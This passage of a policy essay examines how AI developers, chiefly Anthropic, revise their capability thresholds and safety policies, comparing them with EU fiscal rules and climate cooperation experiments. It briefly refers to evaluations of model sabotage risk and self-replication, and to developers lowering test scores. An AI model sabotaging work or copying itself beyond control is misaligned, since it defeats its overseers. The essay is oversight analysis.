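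Von Hagen and Wolff found that once the EU's fiscal rules were in force, governments used stock-flow adjustments to hide deficits. They did so most for the part of the deficit that came from recessions, when real cuts are most painful. The estimate that the 3 percent ceiling improved budget balances by 1.5 percent of GDP used reported deficits, so some of that improvement may also have been bookkeeping.

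AI developers have the same incentive. A developer benefits most from reading its test results generously when a model is near a threshold and the safeguards would be expensive. This doesn't show that developers cheat, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though the wording allowed it not to.

This method of detection does not transfer well to AI. Von Hagen and Wolff could check deficit figures against debt figures because the two had to add up, but no identity connects a benchmark score to what a model can do. A developer that gave its model fewer attempts or worse tools would get a lower score and leave no residual. The nearest substitute is a second score from an outsider who tests the same model. One gap between the two scores would prove little, but gaps that appeared mostly when the developer's score was just below a cut-off would be suspicious, as are adjustments that grow when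 a deficit limit is binding.

In 2005, EU governments refused to give Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the power to audit their accounts. They relented in 2010, after Greece revised its 2009 deficit from 3.7 percent of GDP to more than 12 percent.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

As written, Anthropic's 2025 policy was the strictest of the three developers' policies. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to delay training or deployment.

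Anthropic abandoned much of this design in February 2026, explaining that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't support a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and came after more powerful models had arrived. It called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

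The ambiguity did little harm inside Anthropic, which applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution and found the cost reasonable. It mattered more outside the company, because Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade rivals and governments to act, and "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for imposing costs on a whole industry. Anthropic's other reasons for revising its policy were a political climate hostile to regulation and higher levels of security that it could not reach alone. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

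Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it moved the most demanding requirements into its recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to keep its own existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

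The policy still requires delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic can't yet match them. To recognize either situation, Anthropic needs to know about rivals' unreleased models, and it admits it will often lack that knowledge.

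### Does a threshold bind if it can move?

The obvious objection to letting companies revise their own thresholds is that a threshold requires nothing of a company until a model gets close, and if the company can rewrite it then, it never constrains anything. This objection is hardest for Anthropic to answer in the case of its threshold for AI research. Until February 2026, the next level was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. That month, Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this level. Its new policy removed the level and kept only a higher one, based on doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic then reworded the higher level and, by November, had declared it met.

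In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to the written case. They also worry that dropping the promise to pause makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because the company would have had to sacrifice something to give it. A report in which the company calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway won't have the same effect. They are concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, though they hope that others will also adopt Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

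Anthropic's defence is that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund found a footnote in the old version that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy rewarded concealment, since declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. The same incentive led European governments to creative accounting.

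Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. They would rather see the promise dropped openly than see Anthropic pause and fall behind or invoke the escape clause. They are right that openly dropping a promise is better than making one with a hidden escape clause. But they also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The February policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers models that could dramatically accelerate research.

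The case against Anthropic is also incomplete, because the company did much of what the old level would have required. It published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 without deciding that the model had crossed that level. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to those requirements.

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the line is

Anthropic's hope that thresholds would prompt collective action raises a problem that also arises in climate policy. All countries would gain by staying below a dangerous level of warming, but each would rather the others paid for it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg turned this problem into a laboratory game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

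Students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost 15 euros. Players could propose a target and pledge contributions before choosing, but the pledges were not binding.

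When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. Each player's fair share is 15 chips, which costs 6 euros. If the other nine players have contributed 135 chips in total, giving that share saves the player from losing 15 euros, and giving even one chip less causes the whole loss.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and cooperation collapsed. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, who also gets the usual 5 cents, but the chip costs 1 euro. The ten players together gain 2 euros from each chip, so they all do better if everyone contributes, but a player who contributes alone loses money. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from 10 to 20 euros,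 did not make cooperation collapse.

In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that narrowing the range restored cooperation only below a certain width. The payoffs in the first experiment suggest why. An extra chip pays for itself if 15 euros divided by the width of the range, plus 5 cents, exceeds 1 euro. The range therefore has to be narrower than about 16 chips, or roughly 5 percent either side of 150, which is far more precise than any estimate of where AI becomes dangerous.

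The comparison has limits. Students risking a few euros in a single round can't watch one another over several years, as AI companies can, and no government could fine them. Rival companies also differ in size and in how much they stand to lose. In the game, disaster was certain if the group fell short, but AI developers don't know whether their thresholds mark any sudden change in danger.

That last difference makes the finding more worrying. If risk rises smoothly, each company that holds back lowers the danger for everyone by a small amount but bears the whole burden itself, so it has the same incentive as a player facing an uncertain threshold. Better evidence about the danger would not change this, because it would confirm that there is no threshold to coordinate on. A conventional threshold might help if companies couldn't move it themselves and a regulator attached a large enough penalty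 to crossing it without safeguards. Each company would then face a known threshold with a known loss, even though nothing about the models changes there.

### Learning and moving the line

A policy that never changed would be worse, because developers learn that tests are faulty and threat models are wrong. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both revise the measures they use to apply their thresholds. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test that leaked a clue to its answers. This did not help Astra stay below Critical, because the released model had scored zero on the test. But if OpenAI goes ahead with retiring two of the High-level tests that Astra passes, the evidence that the model belongs at High will look weaker. Both decisions could be sound, but the second needs a better explanation because it favours the company.

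Google DeepMind may lower its alert thresholds if progress speeds up and the safety buffer becomes too small, or raise them after a model crosses one while remaining far from the critical level. Raising them is reasonable for an early warning, but repeated increases could eliminate most of the buffer. If each increase moved the alert threshold halfway to the critical level, three increases would shrink a buffer of 1.5 doublings of risk to about 0.2. The framework doesn't state the alert thresholds' values or commit the company to announcing when they change, so outsiders might never notice a change.

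The direction of a company's past revisions is some evidence of its motives. If a threshold is the company's best estimate, nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will loosen or tighten it, since the company would already have allowed for any predictable change. The chance that six honest revisions would all loosen the rules would then be about 1 in 64. In practice, honest revisions should loosen the rules somewhat more often than they tighten them, because a company that starts with a large safety margin to cover what it doesn't know can shrink that margin as its tests improve.

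Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy, according to its change log. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI research. It also turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, and doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its stricter security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued, plausibly, that the biological danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. Even so, the thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025 were ones its models had not reached, while it dropped the insider requirement and the entry-level researcher threshold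 when they applied or soon would.

Outsiders can find this pattern only because Anthropic keeps such a log. It also publishes marked-up comparisons for its four revisions between the February rewrite and July 2026. Google DeepMind's framework lists the changes in its latest version but gives only the dates of earlier versions.

Developers could make it much easier to tell whether they revised a threshold because they learned something or to avoid crossing it, by stating the new rule and the reasons for it before testing the next model. If an alert threshold is too sensitive to publish, a company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the threshold. An auditor could later confirm that the company had not changed the threshold after seeing the model's score.

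A developer should also apply each new rule to its old models. Suppose three earlier models scored 40, 55 and 62 on a test with a cut-off of 50, and the developer raises the cut-off to 65. The two models that were above the cut-off are now below it, so the developer has to explain why it was wrong to require safeguards for them, or why the same score has become less dangerous. If the developer replaces the test, it can run the new one on the old models, which would also preserve the record of how fast the ability is growing.

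The public change log should then give the old rule, the new one, the reason for the change, the re-scored models and how close the company's best model was to the threshold at the time. Anthropic already keeps a similar record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One entry records that Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, ahead of a deadline of January 2027. A developer could keep the same record for its thresholds.

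Sometimes a company will discover a fault in a rule only by looking at a new model's results, as OpenAI might have done with its protein test. The company could then hold that model to the stricter of the old and new rules until the next model arrives. If the old rule was faulty, the company will have applied unnecessary safeguards to at most one generation of models.
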